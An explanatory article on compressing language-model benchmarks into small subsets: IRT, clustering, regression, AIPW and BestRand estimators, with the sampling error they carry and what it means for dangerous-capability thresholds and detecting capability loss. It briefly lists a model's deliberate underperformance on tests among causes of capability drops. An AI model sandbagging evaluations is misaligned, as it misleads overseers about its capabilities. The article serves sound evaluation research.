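# How reliable compressed benchmark subsets are for safety decisions about AI models

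## What a compressed benchmark is and which decisions rest on it

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Developers, outside evaluators and governments treat these scores as evidence of what a model can do. A compressed benchmark is a small subset of a full benchmark, with a few dozen or a few hundred questions instead of thousands. Evaluators use a model's answers to the subset to estimate its score on the full benchmark.

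The main reason to compress a benchmark is cost. A single run of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions across many disciplines, cost about $2,200 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks commercial models. Tests in which the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools before it is scored, can cost more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports costs of up to $2,829 for one run of the agent benchmark GAIA, and about $40,000 for running nine models through nine agent benchmarks once. Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a careful evaluator would want perhaps eight runs of everything, which would raise the $40,000 to $320,000. Developers also pay for tests repeatedly during training. Pythia, a family of 16 research models, was released with 154 saved training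 stages for each model, so anyone who wants to follow how a skill develops across the family has 2,464 versions to test.

*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim about how much of this expense is avoidable. Its main example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions on subjects from marketing to elementary mathematics. The paper reports that 100 well-chosen questions are enough to estimate a model's accuracy on the whole exam with an average error of under two percentage points. At that ratio, a $2,200 run would cost about $16.

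An *item* is one question or task. The *full benchmark* is the complete set of items, and the *compressed subset* is the small selection of items that stands in for it. Not every shortened benchmark is a compressed subset. For example, the index described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes 40 hard problems out of the 70 in CritPt v2, a physics benchmark. Because those problems were chosen for their difficulty, the score on them is not an estimate of the score on all 70, which the firm reports separately.

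### Item response theory

To choose items well, an evaluator needs to know how informative each one is. Many compression methods estimate this with *item response theory* (IRT), a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for human exams and that the GRE and GMAT admission tests still use. Unlike a percentage score, which treats all items alike, IRT uses a table of right and wrong answers to jointly estimate each test-taker's ability and each item's properties.

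The version that matters most here gives each item two parameters:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the ability of the model taking the test. The *difficulty* b is the ability at which a model passes the item half the time, because the exponent is zero when θ equals b. The *discrimination* a sets how sharply the item separates models around that point. If a = 2, a model one unit below the item's difficulty has a 12% chance of passing, and a model one unit above has an 88% chance. If a = 0.5, those chances are 38% and 62%, so a single answer is much less useful for telling the two models apart.

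Ability has no natural unit, so analysts usually set the scale so that the models in their data average zero with a standard deviation of one. On that scale, θ = 3 means a model is three standard deviations above the average. The word "ability" can mislead, because on a benchmark of harmful requests θ may measure how strictly a model refuses. The Rasch model simplifies the formula by giving all items the same discrimination. Maia Polo and colleagues instead extend it by allowing each AI model several abilities, since an item in law and an item in algebra may require different ones.

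### How much one answer is worth

*Fisher information* measures how much one item's answer narrows the estimate of ability, and it depends on the ability level in question. For the two-parameter model it is

I(θ) = a² P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half and shrinks towards zero as the outcome becomes certain. The Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) illustrates the extremes with a frontier model given 1 + 1 and a small model given the Riemann hypothesis. We can predict both results, so we learn almost nothing from the answers.

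The table shows this calculation for two items of the same difficulty (b = 0), one with a = 2 and a less discriminating one with a = 1.

| Ability θ | P(correct), a = 2 | Information, a = 2 | Information, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The sharp item yields 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.0 at θ = 0, but only about 0.01 at θ = 3. An item that separates average models very well is therefore nearly useless for measuring a much stronger one. As the last column shows, the sharp item is four times as informative as the blunt one close to its difficulty, but less informative from θ = 2 upwards. A subset made of the items that best separate today's models may thus lose its value faster than an ordinary selection when a much better model arrives.

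If answers are independent of one another once ability is fixed, the information from each item adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. Truong and Koyejo mention a standard error of 0.3 as a common point at which to stop testing, which requires total information of about 11. Reaching that total takes twelve copies of the sharp item for a model at θ = 0 and more than 1,100 for a model at θ = 3.

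This may not show in the percentage score. On a hundred such items, a model at θ = 3 has a 78% chance of a perfect score, and a model at θ = 4 has a 97% chance. An evaluator who sees 100 out of 100 has a very good estimate of the score but little evidence about which of the two models produced it.

### Calibration models, target models and two kinds of test

The values of a and b have to come from data. *Calibration models* are models that have already answered every item. Researchers use their results to choose the subset and to fit the estimator. Many papers, including *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), call them source models. The *target model* is the new model that answers only the subset.

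Truong, Tu and colleagues, in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, followed this pattern on HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite. They estimated the difficulty of more than 78,000 questions from the answers of 183 language models. They then tested Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers they had not used to estimate the difficulties, on Civil Comments, one of HELM's datasets. They treated the ability estimate from all of that dataset's questions as the true value and checked how close the estimate from the first 200 selected questions came to it. The estimate was closer when the questions were chosen by Fisher information than when they were drawn at random.

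That experiment used an *adaptive test*, in which the evaluator picks each next item based on the model's answers so far. The evaluator starts with a provisional estimate of the model's ability, gives it the item that is most informative at that level, and updates the estimate from the answer. This repeats until the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out. A *static subset* is a fixed list of items that every model answers. Unlike a static subset, an adaptive test can move a strong model on to harder items, if the pool contains any. But two models that take an adaptive test may have few items in common, so comparing them depends on accurate difficulty estimates. With a static subset, the evaluator can compare the two models' answers item by item.

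How far to trust either kind of test depends a good deal on how the target model compares with the calibration models. Estimating the score of a model similar to them is *interpolation*, and estimating the score of one stronger than any of them is *extrapolation*. Researchers can imitate extrapolation with old data. In one experiment, *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* ranks models by score, calibrates on the bottom half or the bottom 70%, and tests only on the top 30%. Interpolation and extrapolation are easy to confuse in practice because an estimator returns a number in both cases.

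### Error and order

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) defines several measures of how a score estimated from a subset can be wrong. The *estimation error* for a model is its estimated score minus its true score on the full benchmark, in percentage points. The mean absolute error, which most papers report, is the average of these errors across models, ignoring their signs. The *common shift* is the average with the signs kept. It measures the part of the error that all the models share because the subset happens to be easier or harder than the full benchmark.

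*Rank agreement* measures how closely the order of the models on the subset matches their order on the full benchmark, ignoring the gaps between their scores. The Spearman coefficient is the correlation between the two lists of ranks. The Kendall coefficient is the share of model pairs that are in the same order on both lists, minus the share in the opposite order. Ten models make 45 pairs, so if the subset reverses three of them, the Kendall coefficient is (42 − 3)/45, or 0.87. Both coefficients equal 1 when the two orders are identical.

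Suppose, for illustration, that a subset gives these results:

| Model | Full benchmark | Subset estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 56% | +6 |
| B | 56% | 61% | +5 |
| C | 70% | 77% | +7 |

The subset ranks the models in the correct order, so both coefficients equal 1. Its scores are all shifted by the same six points, so the mean absolute error is also six points. Whether the subset is good enough depends on how it will be used.

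### Three decisions

Ranking models is the least demanding use of a compressed benchmark. A customer choosing a supplier, or a developer choosing which of several training runs to continue, needs to know which model is better, and the subset in the table is flawless for that. Rankings also tend to hold when a benchmark is cut heavily. Hugging Face reports that evaluators could reduce the computation for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and keep nearly the same order, and suggests this is because a small part of the items often accounts for the differences between models. The comparable reduction for agent benchmarks is only a factor of 2 to 3.5, because each task is a long run with its own randomness.

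Detecting *capability loss* means noticing a drop in what a model can do. This involves comparing two versions of the same model, and the difference may be small. The drop may come from fine-tuning, shrinking the model to cut running costs, a server fault or deliberate underperformance. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues point out in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) that a provider may also change the model without announcing it or changing the interface. They argue that cheap tests would let developers check many more training stages and settings.

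If both versions of a model answer the same static subset, the subset shifts their scores by similar amounts, so most of that shift cancels in the comparison. Suppose model C scores 70% on the full benchmark and a cheaper version scores 67%. The subset might well show 77% and 74%, which are both too high but still reveal the three-point fall. On 100 items, however, three points are only three answers. Many models answer with some randomness, so an unchanged model can differ from itself by that much between runs. Artificial Analysis repeats several of its smaller benchmarks three or five times. A subset can also miss a loss confined to one subject. If that subject supplies 200 of 14,000 items, a random hundred will contain about one or two of them, and a model that had forgotten the whole subject would score almost the same as before. Rank agreement gives little warning of either problem,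 because researchers usually compute it over many different models, whose scores are much further apart than those of two versions of one model.

Some developers' policies, and some rules, set a *dangerous-capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. Deciding whether a model has reached it requires an absolute score. If the threshold in the example were 60% on the full benchmark, the subset would put model B above it, at 61%, when its true score is 56%. The developer would then take some unnecessary precautions. A subset that was six points too hard would be worse, since a model with a true score of 64% would score 58% and go ahead without the safeguards. Both errors could happen even if the subset ranked the models perfectly. When the aim is to detect a loss, comparing a model with its earlier version cancels the shift. Here, other models' scores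 can help correct it only if the evaluator has also run some of those models on the full benchmark.

The model in question is usually the strongest its developer has built, and it may be stronger than any calibration model, which would make the estimate an extrapolation. Items that separated earlier models well will tend to be too easy for it (see the θ = 3 row of the information table). Nearly every calibration model failed the items at the right level, so the difficulty and discrimination estimates for those items depend on a handful of correct answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their own reduced tests will need to be recalibrated and revalidated for future models.

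Errors from compression add to any errors in the full benchmark. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that underestimating agents has more serious consequences as people give them harder tasks and more autonomy. Its March 2026 results suggest that even modest limits on how much computation an agent may use cause tests to underestimate what models can do on cybersecurity tasks. A compressed subset of a test with such a limit could reproduce the full score exactly and still underestimate the model's abilities.

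## How items are chosen and full scores are estimated

A compression method first chooses the items that the target model will answer, then estimates the full-benchmark score from those answers. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, divide the problem this way, as does *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*. Researchers can combine steps from different methods, for example by keeping one method's items and replacing its estimation formula. Separating the steps also makes a method's assumptions about the target model easier to see, because most of them enter at the estimation step.

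A small example illustrates most of the methods. Three calibration models, called Weak, Middle and Strong, have answered all six items of a benchmark. A 1 marks a correct answer.

| Item | Weak | Middle | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 17% | 67% | 83% |

The evaluator can give the target model only two items, 2 and 5. The target passes item 2 and fails item 5, and the evaluator wants to estimate its score on all six.

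### Random sampling

The simplest method is to draw the subset at random and report the share of right answers. If the draw produced items 2 and 5, the estimate is 50%. This method doesn't use the calibration models, so it assumes nothing about how the target resembles them. It only requires that every item had the same chance of selection. However, the estimate depends on which items are drawn, and the calculation doesn't correct for an unusually hard pair. A draw of items 5 and 6 would have given 0% for any model that fails both.

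Maia Polo and colleagues also consider stratified sampling, which makes the choice of items less random by spreading them evenly over a benchmark's subjects. MMLU has 57 subjects, so a subset of 100 items has two from each of 43 subjects and one from each of the other 14. This suits MMLU because its overall score is an average of the subject scores.

### Clustering

In the example, one calibration model fails items 2, 3 and 4, and every other calibration model passes all three, so there seems little point in giving the target all of them. Clustering methods use this redundancy. The evaluator sorts the items into groups, picks one item to represent each group, and weights the target's answer by the size of the group.

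Maia Polo and colleagues describe each item by its list of calibration answers, which is 0, 1, 1 for item 2. They group these lists with k-means, a standard algorithm that forms a set number of groups whose members lie close to the group's average. With two groups, items 1 to 4 form one and items 5 and 6 form the other. The item nearest to each group's average represents that group. Items 2, 3 and 4 tie in the first group, and items 5 and 6 tie in the second, so items 2 and 5 are a valid choice. Item 2 then represents four items and item 5 represents two, so the estimate is (4 × 1 + 2 × 0)/6, or 67%.

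Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*, introduced the approach for classification tasks, where a model assigns a probability to each possible label. That gives them more to work with than a right or wrong answer. Their procedure has four steps:

1. For each item, record the probability that each calibration model gave to the correct label, on a scale stretched so that it has no upper or lower limit.
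2. For each pair of items, compute the correlation of these values across the calibration models, and treat strongly correlated items as close together.
3. Find the set of items, called anchor points, that minimises the total distance from every item to its nearest anchor.
4. Average the target's probabilities on the anchors, weighting each by the size of its cluster.

Two items can be perfectly correlated even if one is much harder than the other, so the weighted average may be far from the true score even when it ranks models correctly. Vivek and colleagues intend the weighted average only for ranking. To estimate performance, they offer a second formula, the Anchor Point Predictor. For each unseen item, they fit a straight line relating the calibration models' probabilities on that item to their probabilities on its anchor, then use the line to predict the target model's probability on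 the unseen item.

The weighted average works only if items that rose and fell together among the calibration models also do so for the target. The predictor also requires the target to follow the same straight lines. Vivek and colleagues have no rigorous theory of which calibration models will meet these conditions for a given target, but their rule of thumb is to choose models from several families.

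Unequal weights can also make a capability loss harder to detect. If one anchor stands for 5% of a benchmark, a changed answer on that item moves the estimate by five percentage points, even if the change is just ordinary variation between runs.

### Predicting the unseen answers

Item response theory offers a way to estimate each answer that the evaluator did not collect. Maia Polo and colleagues call their version performance-IRT, or *p-IRT*. It works as follows:

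1. Fit the IRT model to the calibration answers, which gives parameters for every item in the full benchmark.
2. Give the target the subset, and find the ability that makes its answers most probable, holding the item parameters fixed.
3. Use that ability to calculate the target's chance of passing each item it has not seen.
4. Add these probabilities to the number of right answers on the subset, and divide by the total number of items.

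Three models are far too few to fit reliable parameters, so for the example take them as given. All six items have a discrimination of 2. The difficulties are −1.5 for item 1, −0.5 for items 2 to 4, 0.5 for item 5 and 1.5 for item 6. A pass on item 2 and a fail on item 5 are jointly most probable at θ = 0, halfway between the two difficulties. At that ability the target has a 95% chance on item 1, 73% on items 3 and 4, and 5% on item 6. The estimate is

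(1 + 0 + 0.95 + 0.73 + 0.73 + 0.05) / 6 = 58%

This is lower than the clustering estimate, which counted items 1, 3 and 4 as certain passes. IRT allows for the chance that a model of middling ability will fail one of them.

In the toy example, a third of the estimate comes from real answers. With a subset of 100 of MMLU's 14,000 items, only 0.7% does, and the rest comes from predictions. The method therefore assumes that a few ability numbers describe the target model well enough to predict its other answers, and that items that were hard for the calibration models are also hard for the target.

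Two targets can both pass item 2 and fail item 5 but have very different true scores. The first would also pass items 1, 3 and 4, for a true score of 67%. The second would fail those three but pass item 6, for a true score of 33%. Every formula in this section returns the same estimate for both because the two answers it uses are the same. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors on models like the second, which fail simple questions but answer complicated ones. They suggest that a major change in architecture or training data could produce such a model.

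They also point out that a larger subset will not remove the error from a badly fitting IRT model. Their generalised version, *gp-IRT*, therefore blends the p-IRT estimate with the cluster-weighted mean:

gp-IRT = λ × (cluster-weighted mean) + (1 − λ) × (p-IRT estimate)

The weight λ comes from a simplified error calculation. Suppose that the cluster mean has no bias but a variance v, and that p-IRT has no variance but a bias b. The expected squared error of the blend is then λ²v + (1 − λ)²b², which is smallest at

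λ = b² / (b² + v)

Maia Polo and colleagues estimate v by dividing the average variance of the calibration models' item scores by the number of items in the subset. They also divide by four when the items are cluster representatives, reasoning that these vary less than a random draw. They approximate b by fitting the IRT model on some of the calibration models and measuring its prediction error on the others.

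In the example, the average variance is 1/6, so v is 1/48 for two items. If b is ten percentage points, λ is 0.32 and the blended estimate is 61%. With the same average variance, 100 items and a b of two points, λ would be 0.49. But b is based on p-IRT's errors on the calibration models. If the target is much stronger and p-IRT's error on it is larger, gp-IRT will still give p-IRT the weight that suited the weaker models.

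### Choosing items for their information

Clustering aims for a subset that represents the full benchmark. An alternative is to choose the items with the highest Fisher information. An item's Fisher information depends on the ability level, so *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) chooses items separately for each level.

They started with the answers of more than 5,000 models to six benchmarks, which have 28,632 items between them. For each benchmark they then took these steps:

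1. Remove items on which the models hardly differ, items with an average accuracy above 95%, and items with almost no correlation with the total score.
2. Draw 10,000 random subsets, fit a regression that predicts the full score from each subset's score, and keep the subset with the smallest error on held-out models. This leaves 350 items.
3. Fit an IRT model with a single ability to those 350 items.
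4. Divide the range of abilities into bins. In each bin, take the item with the highest Fisher information at that level, provided it exceeds a minimum, and do not use the same item twice.
5. Fit a second regression, which predicts the full score from the estimated ability and the percentage correct on the chosen items.

The regression in the last step is a generalised additive model, which can fit a curve, because equal steps in ability do not correspond to equal steps in percentage score. The six subsets have 858 items in total, ranging from 93 for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a story, to 237 for the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. In a joint version, Kipnis and colleagues use the results on all six subsets to estimate each full score, because a model's score on one benchmark helps predict its scores on the others.

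The method assumes that the target's ability and subset score relate to its full score as they did for the calibration models. The IRT fit also assumes that the calibration models' answers are independent of one another once ability is taken into account. Kipnis and colleagues doubt this because many of their models are fine-tuned versions of others. They write that, in the extreme case, it would be like analysing a test taken by batches of clones. The first step can also make capability loss harder to detect. It removes items that nearly every model passes because they don't help separate models with normal skills, but a model that had lost a basic skill might fail exactly those items.

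Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fit a separate two-parameter IRT model to each benchmark, using 102 calibration models. Their adaptive test gives every target the same first item, then uses Fisher information to choose each later item based on the target's answers so far. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the same procedure for safety benchmarks.

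Suppose the test in the toy example begins with item 2. The target passes, so its estimated ability rises and item 5 becomes the most informative. The target then fails item 5, so the estimate falls back to zero and the next item is 3 or 4. Items 1 and 6 would come up early only if the target kept failing or kept passing.

If the target model has passed every item so far, as it may have after the first answer, its ability has no finite best estimate, because a higher ability always makes those answers more probable. Hofmann and colleagues solve this by combining the answers with a prior distribution that makes extreme abilities less plausible from the start. They stop the test after a set number of items, but they also describe a flexible rule that stops it once the standard error is smaller than the average gap in ability between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard.

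Such a test produces an estimate of the model's ability. The percentage of right answers would mean little, since a strong model and a weak one may both pass about half of the items selected for them. If a developer defines its dangerous-capability threshold as a percentage on the full benchmark, it would have to convert the ability estimate into a score, for instance by predicting the model's result on every unseen item, as p-IRT does.

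The adaptive test can extend to models better than any calibration model, but only if its item difficulties are accurate at that level. Hofmann and colleagues explain that all the items no calibration model solved receive essentially the same maximum difficulty. A stronger target model soon reaches these items, and the fitted model cannot distinguish the harder ones from the easier ones. The researchers recommend regularly refitting the model with results from newer models.

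### Regression on the subset answers

The last step of metabench is a regression, which can also be used without the IRT model before it. The evaluator fits a formula that predicts a model's full score from its answers on the subset, using the calibration models as data points. Zhang and colleagues do this with a random subset and *ridge regression*.

In the toy example, Weak failed items 2 and 5 and scored 17%, Middle passed only item 2 and scored 67%, and Strong passed both and scored 83%. A formula that starts at 17% and adds 50 points for passing item 2 and 17 points for passing item 5 fits all three scores exactly, apart from rounding. The target passed only item 2, so its estimated full score is 67%.

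Real cases have less to pin the formula down. With 100 items and 30 calibration models, infinitely many sets of weights would usually fit the data perfectly, and most would predict badly for a new model. Ridge regression chooses among them by adding a penalty for large weights. It minimises

Σ (full score − w₀ − Σ wᵢxᵢ)² + c Σ wᵢ²

where xᵢ is a model's answer to item i, wᵢ is the weight of that item, and the first sum runs over the calibration models. The evaluator sets c by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts calibration models left out of the fit. Zhang and colleagues also try a more laborious version, in which they draw 10,000 random subsets, fit a ridge regression to each and keep the subset that does best in cross-validation. Another variant, the lasso, penalises the absolute size of the weights, which forces most of them to exactly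 zero. The items with weights left over form the subset, so a single calculation performs both steps.

Regression assumes that subset answers relate to the full score in the same way for the target as for the calibration models. This can fail when the target is stronger than those models. In the toy example, a target that could pass all six items would pass items 2 and 5, and the formula would estimate its score at 83%, which is Strong's score and the highest estimate the formula can give. Such an underestimate is unsafe when a developer is judging whether a model has reached a dangerous-capability threshold.

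*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* refines both steps. It chooses items with *minimum redundancy maximum relevance* (mRMR), an algorithm based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. An item's relevance is the mutual information between the calibration models' answers to it and their full scores. Its redundancy is its average mutual information with the items already chosen. The algorithm starts with the most relevant item and repeatedly adds the one with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy.

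With only three calibration models, items 2 to 5 all have the same relevance, about 0.92 bits. If the algorithm picks item 2 first, item 3 has a redundancy of 0.92 bits and a ratio of 1, because its answer pattern is identical. Item 5 shares only 0.25 bits with item 2, so its ratio is about 3.7 and the algorithm picks it next. Items 1 and 6 have zero relevance because the three models gave the same answer to each. The algorithm therefore has no basis for choosing item 6, which all three models failed, even though that item would separate Strong from a better model.

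To estimate the score, the paper uses *kernel ridge regression*. Ordinary ridge regression gives each item a fixed number of points, but passing two particular items together may mean more, or less, than the sum of the two. The kernel version lets pairs of items count as well. It does so by comparing models. For items marked right or wrong, the similarity between two models is

(number of subset items that both passed + 1)²

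and the target's estimate is a weighted sum of its similarities to the calibration models. The weights come from a penalised fit to the calibration models' full scores. The estimate thus depends entirely on how the target's passes overlap with those of earlier models.

### Using predictions to correct a random sample

A plain mean needs no assumptions about the target, but it doesn't use any information from earlier models. Zhang and colleagues combine that information with the target's answers on the subset using *augmented inverse propensity weighting* (AIPW), a technique statisticians developed for data with missing entries. Here the missing entries are the target's answers to the items outside the subset.

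They first draw a random subset and give it to the target. Then they fit a ridge regression in the opposite direction from the one above: the items are now the data points, and the calibration models' answers to an item are the inputs used to predict the target's answer to it. This requires a new regression for every target, but it yields a prediction for each item in the full benchmark. For a subset of n items out of N, the estimate is

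AIPW = (mean answer on the subset) + ((N − n)/N) × (mean prediction on the unseen items − mean prediction on the subset)

The second term corrects for a subset that looks easier or harder than the rest of the benchmark. In the toy example, a very crude predictor is the share of calibration models that passed each item. It averages 50% on items 2 and 5 and 58% on the other four, which suggests that the sampled pair is somewhat hard. The correction is 4/6 of the 8.3-point gap, or 5.6 points, which raises the estimate from 50% to 56%.

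AIPW is a *consistent* estimator, meaning that it approaches the true score as the subset grows, even if the predictor is poor. Suppose the predictor is fixed in advance. Because the subset is drawn at random, the difference between the mean prediction on the subset and the mean prediction on the unseen items averages zero over repeated draws, however wrong the individual predictions are. This difference also tends to shrink as the subset grows, leaving the plain mean of the real answers, which approaches the true score. If a useless predictor gives every item 90%, the two mean predictions are identical and AIPW returns exactly the plain mean of the real answers. A predictor that rates easy items as hard and hard items as easy will push a particular estimate in the wrong direction, but upwards in some draws and downwards in others.

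Zhang and colleagues fit their predictor on the subset itself rather than fixing it in advance, so a small subset can leave some bias. The argument also depends on random selection. If the evaluator chose the items by clustering or Fisher information, the two average predictions could differ systematically, and the correction would no longer average out.

AIPW estimates are therefore right in the long run even if the target does not resemble the calibration models, but they are more precise than a plain mean only if it does. The possible reduction in variance grows with the square of the correlation between predicted and actual answers, so there is no reduction for a target whose answers are unrelated to those of the calibration models.

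### Picking the best of many random subsets

AIPW corrects an unlucky draw afterwards. BestRand, the method that Ling and colleagues propose, tries to avoid using one in the first place. Its only data about other models come from a few *probe models*, which are calibration models that need not answer the full benchmark. To build a subset of k items, the evaluator does the following:

1. Draw a random pool of items, by default four times as large as the subset, and run the probe models on it. The default is five probe models.
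2. Calculate each probe model's average score on the whole pool.
3. Draw many candidate subsets of k items from the pool, by default 128, and calculate each probe model's average score on every candidate.
4. Keep the candidate whose probe averages are closest to the pool averages, measured by the sum of the squared differences, and give it to every target model.

The estimate is then the plain mean of the target's answers. The third step takes little compute because the evaluator already has the probe models' answers and only averages them in different combinations. For a subset of 100 items, the five probe models answer 400 items each, or 2,000 answers in total. Running five calibration models on all of MMLU would require about 70,000 answers.

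The toy benchmark is small enough to use all six items as the pool and check all 15 pairs, with Weak, Middle and Strong as the probe models. On items 2 and 5, the three models average 0%, 50% and 100%, compared with 17%, 67% and 83% on all six items. No pair matches the full averages more closely, because two items allow only scores of 0%, 50% and 100%. A subset of a hundred items can match them much more closely.

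The search is meant to reduce the common shift, the part of the error that all models share. It works to the extent that the same items are easy or hard for both the probe models and the target. If a new model's strengths were unrelated to those of the probe models, the subset would be about as good as a random draw. BestRand uses the probe models only to choose items, so the estimate would not rely on a formula derived from them that was wrong for the new model.

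## Sampling theory: how much error a small subset carries

An evaluator can calculate the likely error of a random subset before running any model on it, using only the number of items and a rough estimate of the model's score.

### The error of a random subset

Suppose a model passes a share p of the N items in the full benchmark, and treat its answers as fixed. If each right answer counts as 1 and each wrong answer as 0, these marks have a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging k independent draws divides the variance by k. The evaluator never draws the same item twice, which shrinks the variance by a further factor of (N − k)/(N − 1). The *standard error*, meaning the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated draws, is therefore

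SE = √(p(1 − p)/k) × √((N − k)/(N − 1))

The second factor is close to 1 when the subset is a small part of the benchmark, and zero when k = N. The table gives the results in percentage points for a model with a true score of 70%.

| Items in subset | SE, drawn from 14,000 | SE, drawn from 1,000 | Mean absolute error, drawn from 14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
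| 200 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.1 |

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the mean absolute error is about 0.8 times the standard error. Halving either figure takes roughly four times as many items. The size of the full benchmark hardly matters unless the subset is a large part of it, so 100 items drawn from a million would also have a standard error of 4.6 points. The model's score matters more, since the standard error for 100 items falls to 2.2 points at a true score of 95%.

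These figures are a baseline for the methods in the previous section. Maia Polo and colleagues report an average error of under two points from 100 MMLU items. At a true score of 70%, a random subset would need about 330 items to match that. The reduction in items must come from the calibration models, which the random-subset formula does not need. The formula also holds when many items are related, such as ten questions about the same passage, as long as the evaluator draws items individually and at random from a fixed benchmark.

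### The error that models share

The standard error describes one model at a time. When several models answer the same subset, their errors are related because models tend to fail the same items. A draw with too many of those items lowers every score. Ling and colleagues attribute this similarity to shared architectures, overlapping training data and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Across 50 benchmarks, they found that an average of 99% of model pairs had positively correlated item scores.

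Over repeated draws, the common shift, or the models' average error, has a standard deviation of

s = c(k) σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M), where c(k) = √((N − k)/(k(N − 1)))

Here M is the number of models, σ² is the variance of a model's marks across items, and ρ is the correlation between two models' marks. Ling and colleagues assume, as a simplification, that σ is the same for every model and ρ is the same for every pair. For right-or-wrong marks, σ² is p(1 − p), so c(k)σ is the standard error from above.

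The square root describes the effect of averaging over models. If the models' answers were unrelated, ρ would be zero and the shift would approach zero as M grew, because the errors would cancel. With a positive ρ, only the term (1 − ρ)/M shrinks. With σ² = 0.21, ρ = 0.5 and 100 items out of 14,000, the standard deviation is 4.6 points for a single model and 3.4 points for ten. It never falls below 3.2 points, however many models the evaluator adds, because they all answer the same 100 items.

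### Why a few draws go badly wrong

Under the same assumptions, Ling and colleagues write the error of model m as

Eₘ = c(k) σ (√ρ G + √(1 − ρ) Zₘ)

G and Zₘ are independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. All models share one G for the whole draw, and each model has its own Zₘ. In the example, each of the two parts has a standard deviation of 3.2 points.

The mean absolute error over a large group of models is smallest when G is zero. Only the individual parts then remain, and the mean absolute error is 2.6 points. It has no comparable upper limit. Half of all draws give less than 3.1 points, but about one draw in 22 has a G beyond ±2, which shifts all the scores by at least 6.5 points and makes the mean absolute error at least that large. The distribution is therefore bunched near its lower end, with a long tail to the right. Enormous errors are still very rare because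 G is normally distributed.

The average error over all draws is 3.6 points whatever the value of ρ, because it depends only on each model's own standard error. A paper that reports only this average therefore doesn't show how much larger the error can be on an unlucky draw. On random subsets with 2% of the items, Ling and colleagues measured similar average errors for MMLU (2.3 points) and HellaSwag (2.7 points), but the standard deviation between draws was twice as large for HellaSwag (1.5 points against 0.75). The formula predicts this difference if item difficulty is more consistent across models in HellaSwag than in MMLU.

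BestRand searches for a draw with a small G, but its probe models can remove only the part of the shift that they predict. If they explain a fraction R² of the shift's variance, even a perfect match leaves a standard deviation of s√(1 − R²). Probes that explain three quarters of the variance could therefore at best halve the standard deviation.

### What the shared error means for decisions

The formula for Eₘ also shows how much of the shared error cancels when an evaluator compares models and how much remains when judging one model against a fixed threshold. This is an inference from Ling and colleagues' model, which concerns the accuracy of scores, not the decisions people base on them.

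When an evaluator subtracts one model's score from another's, G drops out. The standard error of the difference is

c(k) σ √(2(1 − ρ))

In the example, the standard error of the difference is 4.6 points. If each model had answered its own random subset, the two errors would be independent and the standard error would be 6.5 points. Using the same items for both models reduces the error about as much as doubling the number of items would. The benefit grows with ρ, which should be higher for two versions of one model than for two unrelated models. At ρ = 0.9, the standard error falls to 2.0 points.

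When models are compared with a fixed threshold, each estimate has its full standard error of 4.6 points, and the errors of different models are in the same direction more often than not. If a developer tests five successive models on one static subset that is too hard, all five will tend to look less capable than they are. The results will agree with one another, but that isn't evidence that the subset is accurate.

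The value ρ = 0.5 is an assumption, but one study suggests that it is realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on the same questions. On many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models of similar accuracy was about equal to the variance of one model's marks. In the notation above, this means that 2σ²(1 − ρ) ≈ σ², so ρ is about 0.5.

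### Variation between items and between runs

So far the model's answers have been fixed. In practice a model may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next, because developers usually let it choose its words partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how much randomness there is. Suppose the model passes item i with probability pᵢ. The variance of its marks then splits into two parts:

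- *item variance*, the variance of pᵢ across items, which exists because some items are harder than others;
- *run variance*, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which exists because answers to the same item vary.

If the evaluator runs each of k items R times and averages the results, the variance of the score is

(item variance + run variance / R) / k

leaving aside the small correction for drawing from a finite benchmark. More items reduce both parts, but more runs reduce only the second. A model that always gives the same answers has no run variance at all, and its score on a subset can still be several points away from its score on the full benchmark.

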